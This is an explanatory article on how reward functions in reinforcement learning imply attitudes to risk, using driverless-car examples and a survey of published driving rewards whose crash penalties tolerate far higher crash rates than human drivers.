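# Why maximising expected return can rank risky outcomes differently from people

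## What does an agent that maximises expected return prefer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Engineers have used it to play Go and chess, cool data centres and control simulated cars. Someone has to write the reward function, which is the rule that determines the rewards and so defines success for the agent. The stakeholder is the person or group whose preferences the reward function should express.

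When the results of an action are uncertain, the agent prefers the course of action with the highest average total reward. People often choose differently. A passenger may agree with the agent about how good each outcome is and still refuse a gamble that the agent accepts. In driving, where the worst outcome is rare and severe, the car may set out when its passenger would rather stay at home.

### One car journey

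Suppose a driverless car has to take a passenger from home to a railway station. Time passes in one-minute steps. At each step the car is in some state, which consists of its position and speed, the traffic around it and the time. The agent picks an action, such as braking or turning onto the motorway. The car then enters a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to that transition. Here the number is −1 for every minute until the car reaches the station. A policy specifies, for each state, which action the agent takes or the probability that it takes each action.

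A trajectory is one complete course of events: the sequence of states and actions from the driveway to the station. (Some tasks never finish, and their trajectories run on without end.) The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, so a drive of 20 minutes has a return of −20. Many problems also include a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

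The return is the plain total when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.95 the −1 for the twentieth minute counts for only about −0.38. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, treats return as equivalent to utility in utility theory, fitness in evolutionary algorithms, and negative cost in control theory.

### From returns to a ranking of risks

Two routes lead to the station. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, when there is a traffic jam. Choosing the motorway is choosing a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. A certain outcome, such as the back road's 30 minutes, is a special case of a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1.

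A reward function and a discount factor together rank both trajectories and lotteries (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*). Trajectories are ranked by their return, and lotteries by their expected return, which is the average of their possible returns weighted by probability. The motorway scores 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28 and the back road −30, so the agent takes the motorway. Saying that the agent "prefers" the motorway means only that its expected return is higher. The ranking covers every lottery that begins from the same starting conditions, including some that no policy based on the current state alone could produce.

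A designer who wrote "−1 per minute" may never have thought about traffic jams, but the agent will still prefer the motorway as long as the chance of a jam stays below 25%. Knox points out that under a reward of this form, the expected return is the mean time to the goal with a minus sign, so the task is to minimise the mean. The spread around the mean does not affect the ranking, so a certain 30 minutes ranks equally with an even chance of 10 or 50.

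A different reward can imply a different attitude to risk. If the passenger's train leaves in 35 minutes and the reward is 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it, the expected return is the probability of catching it. That is 1 for the back road and 0.8 for the motorway.

The discount factor also affects the ranking. If the reward stays at −1 per minute but γ is 0.95, the even chance of 10 or 50 minutes no longer ties with the certain 30. The gamble has the higher expected return, about −13.2 compared with −15.7, because discounting counts later minutes less. A designer who added the discount factor only to help the agent learn would also have made it risk-seeking about the passenger's travel time.

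A misranking is a pair of lotteries that expected return and the stakeholder rank in opposite orders. The passenger with a train in 35 minutes may well prefer the back road, in which case "−1 per minute" misranks the two routes. Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when its ordering of outcome distributions matches the stakeholder's, so a reward function that misranks even one pair is not perfectly aligned. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, the reward function and a typical person agree on five of six pairs of options and disagree only on whether a 10% chance of a crash is worse than staying parked.

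### Order and distance

The passenger and the reward function both rank 20 minutes above 30, and 30 above 60. This ranking is ordinal, so any three numbers in the right order represent it equally well. The returns could be −20, −30 and −60, or they could be −20, −30 and −90 if the designer keeps the −1 per minute and subtracts another 30 for a missed train. With the second set, the motorway averages 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−90) = −34, which is worse than −30, so the agent switches to the back road even though the three journey times are still ranked in the same order.

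The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows the same thing with numbers. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5. If the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, the 5 can be replaced with a 10, because it was already the highest. The second average then becomes 5, which reverses the comparison. Averages of ordinal numbers are therefore meaningless, and comparing lotteries requires cardinal information, which includes information about the size of the gaps between outcomes.

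The usual way to measure the gaps is to ask about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this proposal to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The passenger chooses between a certain 30-minute drive and a lottery between 20 minutes and 60. The probability of 20 minutes is varied until the passenger has no preference, and that probability is the indifference point. An indifference point of 0.75 puts the 30-minute drive three quarters of the way up from the worst outcome to the best, as "−1 per minute" does. A passenger whose indifference point is 0.9 values the 30-minute drive more highly on that scale, and will choose it over a motorway that offers only a 0.8 probability of 20 minutes.

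*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that we can also use lotteries to compare gaps that lie far apart. Suppose someone holds that the step from 30 minutes to 20 is worth as much as the step from 60 to 50. We can express this in terms of choices, without referring to quantities of satisfaction, by saying that the person is indifferent between an even chance of 20 or 60 minutes and an even chance of 30 or 50.

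Theorists have long disagreed about whether such numbers measure anything beyond choices under risk. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned against confusing them with an older notion of utility without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow thought cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Maurice Allais, the best-known critic of expected utility, took the opposite view. The disagreement matters in practice to designers. Suppose a passenger rates a 20-minute drive at ten points, a 30-minute drive at eight and a 60-minute drive at two. The passenger may sincerely be rating how much better one drive is than another, but the points may still fail to predict which gambles the passenger would take.

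### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

One can start from numbers and derive preferences, or start from preferences and derive numbers; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes both directions. A reinforcement-learning agent works in the first. Its designer faces the second, since the stakeholder arrives with preferences and the designer has to find rewards that fit them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when preferences over lotteries fit any set of numbers at all. They need four axioms:

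- Completeness: the stakeholder can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good. Asked about the motorway with its jams and the back road, the passenger has an answer.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle. A passenger who prefers the back road to the motorway, and the motorway to the coast road, prefers the back road to the coast road.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always a break-even mixture. If 20 minutes is better than 30 and 30 better than 60, some chance of a jam makes the motorway exactly as good as the back road.
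- Independence: a possibility common to both options does not affect the choice between them. A passenger who prefers the back road to the motorway still prefers it if a flat tyre is equally likely to cancel the trip on either route.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function u, which assigns a number to every outcome, represents them. This means that the stakeholder finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when the average of u is at least as high under A as under B. An agent that maximises expected return automatically satisfies the axioms, because its utility function is the return. The stakeholder's preferences may or may not satisfy them.

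Philosophers doubt even the mildest of these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doubt about completeness with a choice between two more people who can read and two more who live to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require anyone to rank these options. Most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules.

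Some writers argue against transitivity with an example of three cars. Speed may stand out when someone compares the first car with the second, safety when they compare the second with the third, and beauty when they compare the first with the third, so the three preferences may form a circle. John Broome replies that the worth of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. Another argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which a person with circular preferences trades from one option to the next, pays a little for the last swap, and ends up with the first option again and less money. This is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but it does not show that real stakeholders have none. If a stakeholder's preferences are circular, every reward function must misrank at least one pair of options, because numbers cannot be ranked in a circle.

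### Scale, constant and the length of the journey

The theorem determines the utility function only up to scale and shift. If u fits the stakeholder, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. For example, adding 60 to the returns −60, −30 and −20 and dividing by 40 gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged. The zero and the unit are conventions, as on a thermometer, so a negative return does not mean that the journey went badly.

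The same freedom prevents comparisons between people. Two passengers may rank every lottery the same way even though one dreads missing the train and the other finds it a mild nuisance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their utility functions would not show this difference. A designer working for a group therefore cannot add up the members' utilities without assuming something about how their scales compare.

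Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the agent's ranking, since it multiplies every return by that number. Adding a constant to every reward, unlike adding it to every return, can change the ranking, because a longer trajectory receives the constant more times. Muslimani and colleagues show that in tasks that run forever, with γ below 1, a constant b adds b/(1 − γ) to every return, so the ranking does not change. According to Knox, adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking in general if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, a condition that typical tasks with a goal or a failure state do not meet.

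The drive to the station does not meet this condition either. Adding a bonus of 2 to each minute's −1 gives the three drives returns of 20, 30 and 60, so the jam becomes the best outcome and never arriving would be better still. A designer would probably notice that, but an added penalty can change the agent's choice less obviously. In the version that subtracts 30 for a missed train, the agent chose the back road. Adding a further −3 per minute to make the car hurry changes the returns to −80, −120 and −270. These are still in the right order, so checking the certain outcomes alone would not reveal a problem. But the motorway now averages −118 against −120 for the back road, so the agent chooses the motorway again.

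Some bonuses do cancel out, such as those in potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along an endless trajectory, these bonuses all cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this preserves the ranking of lotteries that have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some choice of Φ will reverse the ranking of a pair of lotteries.

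### The reward hypothesis

The use of rewards rests on a broader claim called the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single numerical signal, the reward. Not everyone in the field accepts it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

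Bowling and colleagues examine what the hypothesis assumes, without affirming or rejecting it. They read it as claiming that, for any preferences over lotteries of this kind, some reward function and discount factor reproduce them. This is true only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which allows the utility of a whole trajectory to be split into rewards for single transitions. Even if all five hold, the hypothesis implies only that a suitable reward function and discount factor exist. As Muslimani and colleagues observe, it does not address the practical difficulty of designing a reward function, which is where most engineers encounter the problem.

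## How can a reward function rank certain outcomes correctly and still misrank a lottery?

Designers often begin with comparisons that nobody would dispute, such as that arriving safely is better than staying parked, which is better than crashing. In a 2024 lecture, Knox gave these three trajectories returns of 10, 0 and −50, which puts them in the right order. The penalty for crashing also looks heavy, since it is five times the size of the return for arriving safely.

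The ranking can go wrong when the same drive might end in either arrival or a crash. If the car has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, the expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Staying parked scores 0, so the agent drives. Muslimani and colleagues, who reuse the example, think a person would probably stay parked. This one reversal lowers the score to about 0.67 on their scale of agreement, which runs from −1 to 1. Neither they nor Knox put the choice to a sample of people, but the assumption is safe, because someone who drove to work and back five days a week at that risk would crash about once a week.

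### The crash threshold

Let q be the probability of a crash. Driving then has an expected return of (1 − q) × success + q × crash, where each word stands for the return of that outcome. As q rises, crashes replace arrivals and the average falls steadily. It equals the return for staying parked when

q = (success − parked) / (success − crash).

This crash threshold is 10/60, or 1 in 6, in the example, so the agent sets out whenever the chance of a crash is lower than that. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same tie between driving and not driving by its probability of success, called the indifference point, which is 5 in 6 here. A policy that crashes more often than the threshold ranks below one that never drives.

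Driving and staying parked rank equally when the loss from one crash cancels the gains from the safe arrivals. If staying parked is worth 0, a safe arrival 10 and a crash −50, one crash cancels five arrivals, so the two options tie at one crash in six trips. A 10% chance of crashing means nine arrivals per crash, so the lottery ranks below staying parked only if a crash is worth less than −90. For a person who would tolerate at most one crash in 10,000 trips, a crash must cancel 9,999 arrivals, so it must be worth −99,990.

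| Return for a crash (success 10, parked 0) | Crash threshold |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10 in 11 |
| −10 | 1 in 2 |
| −50 | 1 in 6 |
| −90 | 1 in 10 |
| −990 | 1 in 100 |
| −99,990 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every row has the three outcomes in the same, correct order. The threshold approaches 1 as the return for a crash rises towards 0, and approaches 0 as that return falls without limit. The threshold can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the three certain outcomes.

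The threshold depends as much on the value of arriving as on the penalty for crashing, so a larger penalty doesn't always lower it. Returns of 1,000, 0 and −5,000 also give a threshold of 1 in 6. Knox and colleagues mention a passenger going to a drug store, who may need medicine urgently or may just want a snack. If the medicine raises the return for arriving from 10 to 100, the threshold rises to 100/150, or 2 in 3. A reward function with a single value for arriving applies the same threshold to both errands.

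Training can also shrink a well-chosen penalty. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Knox warns about clipping, using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked earns 0, driving has the higher expected return only when the chance of a collision is below about one in a million. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1 and the threshold rises to 1 in 2.

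The error in the original example is the return of −50, which a designer can correct. If the stakeholder's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and their threshold is 1 in 10,000, then with returns of 10, 0 and −99,990, expected return ranks all lotteries over these three outcomes as the stakeholder does.

Comparing additional certain outcomes can also narrow down the values, but it may not give the right threshold. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned if it follows a given preference ordering over trajectories. Their return is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, such as trip time and cost. To find the weights, they propose asking a person to choose one trajectory from each of a series of invented pairs. Each pair is designed to rule out about half of the weights that still fit the earlier answers.

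Suppose a passenger says they would accept a delay of up to 60 minutes before giving up the trip, and up to 300 minutes to avoid a minor collision. At −1 per minute, staying at home scores 60 less than arriving on time, and a collision scores 300 less. Setting out and staying at home therefore have equal expected return when the chance of a collision is 60/300, or 1 in 5. But the passenger answered questions only about delays, and may still refuse to set out at that risk.

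### How rewards for single steps move the threshold

Designers usually write rewards for single steps, and the resulting returns can set a threshold that they never considered.

A car on a 10 km trip receives a reward of 1 for each kilometre of progress, so a safe arrival returns 10. If the car crashes halfway, it has already received 5, so the crash itself needs a reward of −55 for the trajectory to return −50. If the designer sets the crash reward to −50, the trajectory returns −45, and the threshold rises from 1 in 6 to 2 in 11.

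In a more extreme case from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing. Its return is 3, compared with 0 for a car that never moves, so even a certain crash ranks above staying parked. A designer can find this fault by comparing the two returns. Milder faults are harder to notice because the reward function still ranks the certain outcomes correctly.

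Longer trips can make the misranking worse. With the same rewards of 1 per kilometre and −55 for a crash, a 100 km trip returns 100 on arrival and −5 after a crash at the halfway point. Staying parked returns 0, so the three outcomes are still ranked correctly, but driving now has the higher expected return unless the chance of a crash is at least 100/105, or about 95%. On trips of more than 110 km, even a certain crash at the halfway point ranks above staying parked.

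Knox and colleagues help explain the change by converting the thresholds into kilometres driven per crash. At the threshold for the 10 km trip, the car completes five drives for each crash and covers another 5 km on the drive that fails, a total of 55 km. At the threshold for the 100 km trip, it completes one drive for every 20 crashes. That is 5 km of completed driving per crash, plus 50 km on the failed drive, which is again 55 km. By rewarding each kilometre with 1 point and deducting 55 for each crash, the designer has accepted one crash every 55 km, whatever the length of the trip.

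If the car instead gets 10 on arrival, −50 for a crash and nothing for progress, the threshold is a 1 in 6 chance of a crash on every trip. That amounts to 55 km per crash on a 10 km trip and 550 km per crash on a 100 km trip. By choosing between a progress reward and an arrival reward, a designer decides whether the acceptable risk of a crash depends on the distance or is the same for every trip, even if the designer has not thought about it.

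Progress rewards also give credit for incomplete trips. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its rides and completes the rest. If the reward is the share of the route covered, both services average 0.5. They much prefer the one that cancels, because a passenger stranded between home and work may be worse off than one who never left.

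Time penalties raise the threshold by making it worse to stand still. Knox and colleagues calculate the returns for a reward function that Isele and others published in 2018 for cars crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Without discounting, a crossing that takes 4 seconds returns 0.8 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. A car that stands still until the time limit of 20 seconds returns −1. Crossing therefore has the higher expected return as long as the probability of a crash is below 1.8/10.9, or about 17%. The time penalty nearly doubles this threshold, which would otherwise be 1 in 11, or about 9%.

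The time limit also affects the result. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where something blocked the car's view. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, standing still now returns −3 and the threshold rises to about 35%. The longer limit therefore makes the agent accept more risk at a blind intersection, where a careful driver would accept less.

Discounting can raise the threshold when the danger comes late. On the 10 km trip, suppose the car covers 1 km a minute and can crash only at the end, after collecting all its progress rewards. The threshold is then 10/55, or about 18%. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, a safe arrival is worth about 6.5 and the crash penalty shrinks from 55 to about 21.3, which raises the threshold to about 31%. Driving simulators often use steps of a tenth of a second, and Knox calculates that at that rate even a discount factor of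 0.99 leaves a reward 23 seconds away with only a tenth of its value. He recommends leaving out discounting when defining any task that has an end.

Experts make mistakes of this kind too. Knox describes a study in which they wrote reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in a small grid. Of these experts, 83% used the rewards to rank states by desirability. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and values in between for the other two states. Because rewards accumulate over many steps, this ranking does not determine which trajectory earns the highest total, even though it seems sensible. When the researchers placed food and water 15 steps apart, 53% of the experts had written reward functions whose reward-maximising policies performed poorly.

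### When a misranking changes behaviour

A misranking has no effect if the agent never has to choose between the misranked options. If the car can choose a guaranteed safe arrival with a reward of 10, it will do so whether the reward for a crash is −50 or −99,990.

The crash value matters again if the safe route is slower. Suppose that each minute of travel lowers the return for arriving by 0.1. With a crash at −50, replacing a return of 10 with a crash loses 60, so an extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the expected return by 0.6. The agent will accept that extra risk to save more than six minutes. With a crash at −99,990, saving six minutes would justify an extra risk of only 6 in a million. The passenger will therefore get a more dangerous drive with the crash at −50, even if they never consider staying at home.

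Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather because a collision is too likely. If the best available driving policy has a 10% chance of crashing in a snowstorm, an agent with returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for not driving and −50 for a crash will still set out. Better training would not help, because the agent already has the policy with the highest expected return.

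The best policy might be safe enough on a clear day, but training may not find it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that engineers can rarely find the best policy in complex environments such as those in robotics. They have to choose among the imperfect policies that training produces. If one policy crashes on 10% of trips and another stays parked, choosing by expected return selects the one that crashes.

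Similar choices arise during learning. Muslimani and colleagues focus on online reinforcement learning, in which the agent's performance counts while it is still learning. A car might eventually drive perfectly after thousands of trips that its passengers would rather not have taken.

A severe penalty can create the opposite problem. With a crash at −99,990, a beginner that crashes on one trip in ten averages −9,990 per trip, so it soon learns to stay parked and gets no more practice. Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to demanding human levels of safety from a reward function. They reply that staying parked is correct for an agent that does not yet drive well enough, and that engineers can start with a better policy or help the agent learn in other ways, such as training with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The true reward function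 stays the same because it defines the task and should not depend on the agent's current skill. This answers the objection in principle, but they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn to drive under such a reward function.

### The whole ranking or only the best policy

An engineer who wants a car that drives well may see no reason to care how the reward function ranks bad drivers. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, one way Abel, Dabney and colleagues define a task is as a set of acceptable behaviours. Under this standard, stakeholders also don't have to compare lotteries they will never face.

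This definition is also easy to meet in theory, and Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" under it. They show that any policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is optimal under some Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current transition. The designer could give the agent 1 for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. But this requires the designer to know the right action in every state beforehand, which is usually what the agent is supposed to discover.

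They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, so a reward function expresses the task only if it reproduces the whole ordering. Bowling and colleagues hold the reward hypothesis to an equally strict standard. The main argument for this standard is that nobody knows in advance which imperfect policies training will produce.

Judging a reward function by its best policy is also unreliable in practice, because engineers usually have to train an agent and watch what it does, and the result depends on the learning algorithm and the test conditions. In the food-and-water study, 68% of the experts fitted their reward functions too closely to the set-up in which they tested them. One expert first tried a reward function that scored an average of 138,092 with a particular learning algorithm, but finally chose one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Driving tests could mislead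 in the same way. On dry roads, where crashes are rare, the car may set out whether its threshold is 1 in 6 or 1 in 10,000, and the difference would appear only when it snows.

Nobody can check every pair of lotteries, and many will never matter. In driving, the most important comparisons are between staying parked and the drives the car might make, including those in bad weather and those under a half-trained policy. Checking only the best policy is riskier in driving than in a board game, because no driver on a public road can reduce the chance of a crash to zero.

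## How did published driving rewards weigh crashes against arrivals?

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey by Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, published in its final form in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These were all the papers they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues devoted to autonomous driving. They then arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Those ten date from 2017 to 2020, so they may not reflect current practice.

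Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test.

### A crash halfway or no trip at all

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" estimates the returns that nine published reward functions give to three trajectories: a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. The paper assumes that any suitable group of stakeholders would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above staying parked.

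The seven come from papers by Dosovitskiy (2017), Jaritz and Liang (both 2018), Jianyu Chen and Min (both 2019), and Toromanoff and Wang (both 2020), each with co-authors. The last column of the table, calculated from the same figures, shows how much driving at the survey's assumed speed it takes before a crash ranks above staying parked.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Driving needed before a crash ranks higher |
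|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy | 501 | 0 | none |
| Jaritz (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | none |
| Liang | 16,900 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Chen | 601.5 | −50 | none |
| Min | about 670 | 0 | a third of a second |
| Toromanoff | 599 | 25 | 2.6 seconds |
| Wang | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | none |

Most of these reward functions give far more for progress than they subtract for a crash. Dosovitskiy's gives 1 point per metre and 3 points for reaching 60 km/h. It subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, on the 0 to 1 damage scale that Knox and colleagues report, and another 2 if the car leaves its lane on the way to the crash. Toromanoff's gives up to 1 point for every tenth of a second of good driving and subtracts 1 point for a crash.

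Penalties for standing still add to the problem. Chen's reward function deducts 1 point per second from a stationary car and 10 points for a collision, so ten seconds of waiting loses as many points as a collision. Wang's deducts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, and a motionless car also loses about 17 points per second for missing its target speed.

Jaritz's task was a racing video game with no separate penalty for crashing, and Knox and colleagues say road standards should not apply to it. Without Jaritz's task, the count is six out of eight.

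Arriving has the highest return under all seven reward functions, at least roughly twice that of crashing halfway, so an agent that learned to drive perfectly would still avoid collisions. The results therefore do not mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. The fault concerns cars that drive imperfectly, because these reward functions rank even the most dangerous driver above a car that stays at home.

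### From an indifference point to kilometres per collision

The other two reward functions put the three outcomes in the right order. One is Isele's, for crossing intersections, and the other comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and others for driving through crowds. Each has an indifference point p, which is 1 minus the crash threshold. Since trips differ in length, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

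kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

If a policy completes a share p of its trips and crashes on the rest, it completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. Including the half trip it covers before crashing, it drives the equivalent of p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trips per crash.

Isele's reward function gives returns of 0.8 for a crossing, −1 for standing still and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Trying to cross and standing still have equal expected return when the chance of a crash is about 0.165 (the crash threshold) and the chance of a safe crossing is about 0.835 (the indifference point). A policy at that point makes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, safe crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 0.02 km, based on the six lanes of 3.35 metres each in the survey's appendix. Counting the half crossing that ends in the crash, the policy drives (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02, or about 0.11 km, per collision.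 Any policy that drives more than about 110 metres between collisions therefore ranks above one that never enters the intersection.

LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward function of the nine. It deducts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 0.1 for every step with acceleration or braking. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. The survey assumes a 40-metre trip that takes 29.6 seconds, slightly faster than a normal walk. Arriving then returns −31.42, standing still for the full 120 seconds returns −120, and a crash halfway returns about −2,342. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its own formula gives −2,342, and only that value fits its reported indifference point of 0.9617.) That indifference point converts to 1.02 km per collision. The agent would set out as long as its chance of hitting someone or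 something within the 40 metres was below about 1 in 26.

### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with the crash records of American drivers, using the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which gives police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate. To estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age, Knox and colleagues multiplied it by 37, an earlier estimate by Peck and others of how much a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more raises the risk of a crash.

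A drunk teenager is estimated to drive roughly 2,000 km per collision. None of the nine reward functions requires a car to be safer than that to rank above one that stays parked. Even under LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashed once per kilometre, 2,000 times as often as the teenager, would rank level with a parked car. Under Isele's, the same is true of a car that crashed once every 110 metres.

The multiplier of 37 is very rough. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.09% multiplies the risk of a fatal injury in a single-vehicle crash by a factor ranging from 11.4 for drivers aged 35 and over to 51.9 for male drivers aged 16 to 20. Applying any such factor to the average teenager is also a problem. Peck and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk*, think that people under 21 who drink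 and drive were probably already more inclined to take risks.

This uncertainty is small next to the gap. With Zador's factors in place of 37, the strictest reward function still tolerates between 1,400 and 6,500 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. Two other differences are harder to measure. Police records omit many minor bumps, while a simulator registers every contact, and a kilometre of 25 trips through crowds is much harder to drive than an average kilometre of American road. Both differences make the reward functions look worse than a like-for-like comparison would, though they seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

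The teenagers' crash rate also measures only how often they crash, not how much risk they or anyone else considers acceptable. Knox and colleagues use it only to estimate a range for what American society tolerates. Because the law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, they reason that the acceptable crash rate lies between a sober teenager's and a drunk teenager's.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

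The survey uses simplified trajectories in which the crash always comes exactly halfway, and until then the car incurs no avoidable penalties and collects the highest rewards available. Where a paper gave too little information about trip length, Knox and colleagues assumed 1 km. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold.

Placing the crash at the halfway point hardly affects the result, because under the seven faulty reward functions a crash comes to outrank staying parked within the first three seconds. The calculations also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Applying Isele's discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the figure of 110 metres to about 145. Using Isele's 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view, without discounting, lowers the 110 metres to about 47.

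The return for staying parked matters more. In four of the nine calculations, including those for Isele and LeTS-Drive, the parked car is already on the road and collects penalties until time runs out. If declining a trip returned 0 instead, as if nobody had switched the car on, all seven faulty reward functions would still rank crashing above staying parked, because their crash returns are all positive. Isele's figure would rise to about 260 metres. But the result for LeTS-Drive would reverse. Its reward function gives nothing for arriving, so even a perfectly safe trip returns −31.42, and the agent would never set out.

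Wang's result is also less secure than the others because the survey holds the car's target speed at 60 km/h, although the agent can lower it. A car that cut its target almost to zero and stood still would collect about 2,290 points, mostly for keeping its distance from other vehicles. That is four times what it would get for arriving.

### Why the crash penalties were so small

Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms such as speed, collisions and lane position, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the terms or their weights until it drove satisfactorily. This process fits the crash weight to a particular learning algorithm and simulator rather than basing it on a decision about how many crashes are acceptable.

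A small crash penalty also has a practical use, because a large one can teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues would instead start training from a better policy, or temporarily soften the true penalty with a shaping reward, an extra reward meant only to guide learning.

They also find a flaw in the case for a permanently small penalty. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes or discourages driving depends on how well the agent currently drives. Suppose arriving returns 10 and staying parked returns 0. An agent that crashes on 30% of its trips will keep driving only if a crash returns more than about −23. Once it crashes on only 1% of trips, it will keep driving if a crash returns more than −990. So a designer might begin at −20, move to −900 when the crash rate reaches 1%, and keep lowering the crash return until it reaches the value that matches the stakeholder's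 threshold. A penalty left at −20 would be far too lenient for the finished car.

The shaping reward ends when the crash return reaches its true value, so the final ranking of policies is the one the stakeholder wanted. This scheme requires the designer to write down the true reward function separately from the training aids. Eight of the ten papers used shaping rewards, for example for staying near the centre of the lane, and none of the eight explicitly separated them from the true reward, so it is difficult to defend their small crash penalties as temporary aids.

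### Driving rewards since 2024

Designers have since varied the form of the crash penalty, but they still tend to choose its size by hand. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) build on the survey and reach a similar judgement. They find a hand-set penalty hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards. Existing safety standards such as ISO 26262 do not define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward, and they call for a framework for validating reward functions.

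In some newer rewards, designers set different penalties for hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car, or raise the penalty with speed, as LeTS-Drive already did. Many also penalise a short time to collision, so the agent loses reward for a near miss. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car also receives this bonus, which lowers the crash threshold if standing still lasts longer than driving.

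The crash values in the following reward functions, from 2025 and 2026, are explained in various ways, but never by a tolerated crash rate. This is a small sample, and other designers may have been more careful.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the reward for an accident at −10 to "strongly discourage" unsafe behaviour. It counts a dangerous stop as an accident, so stopping dangerously carries the same penalty as crashing.

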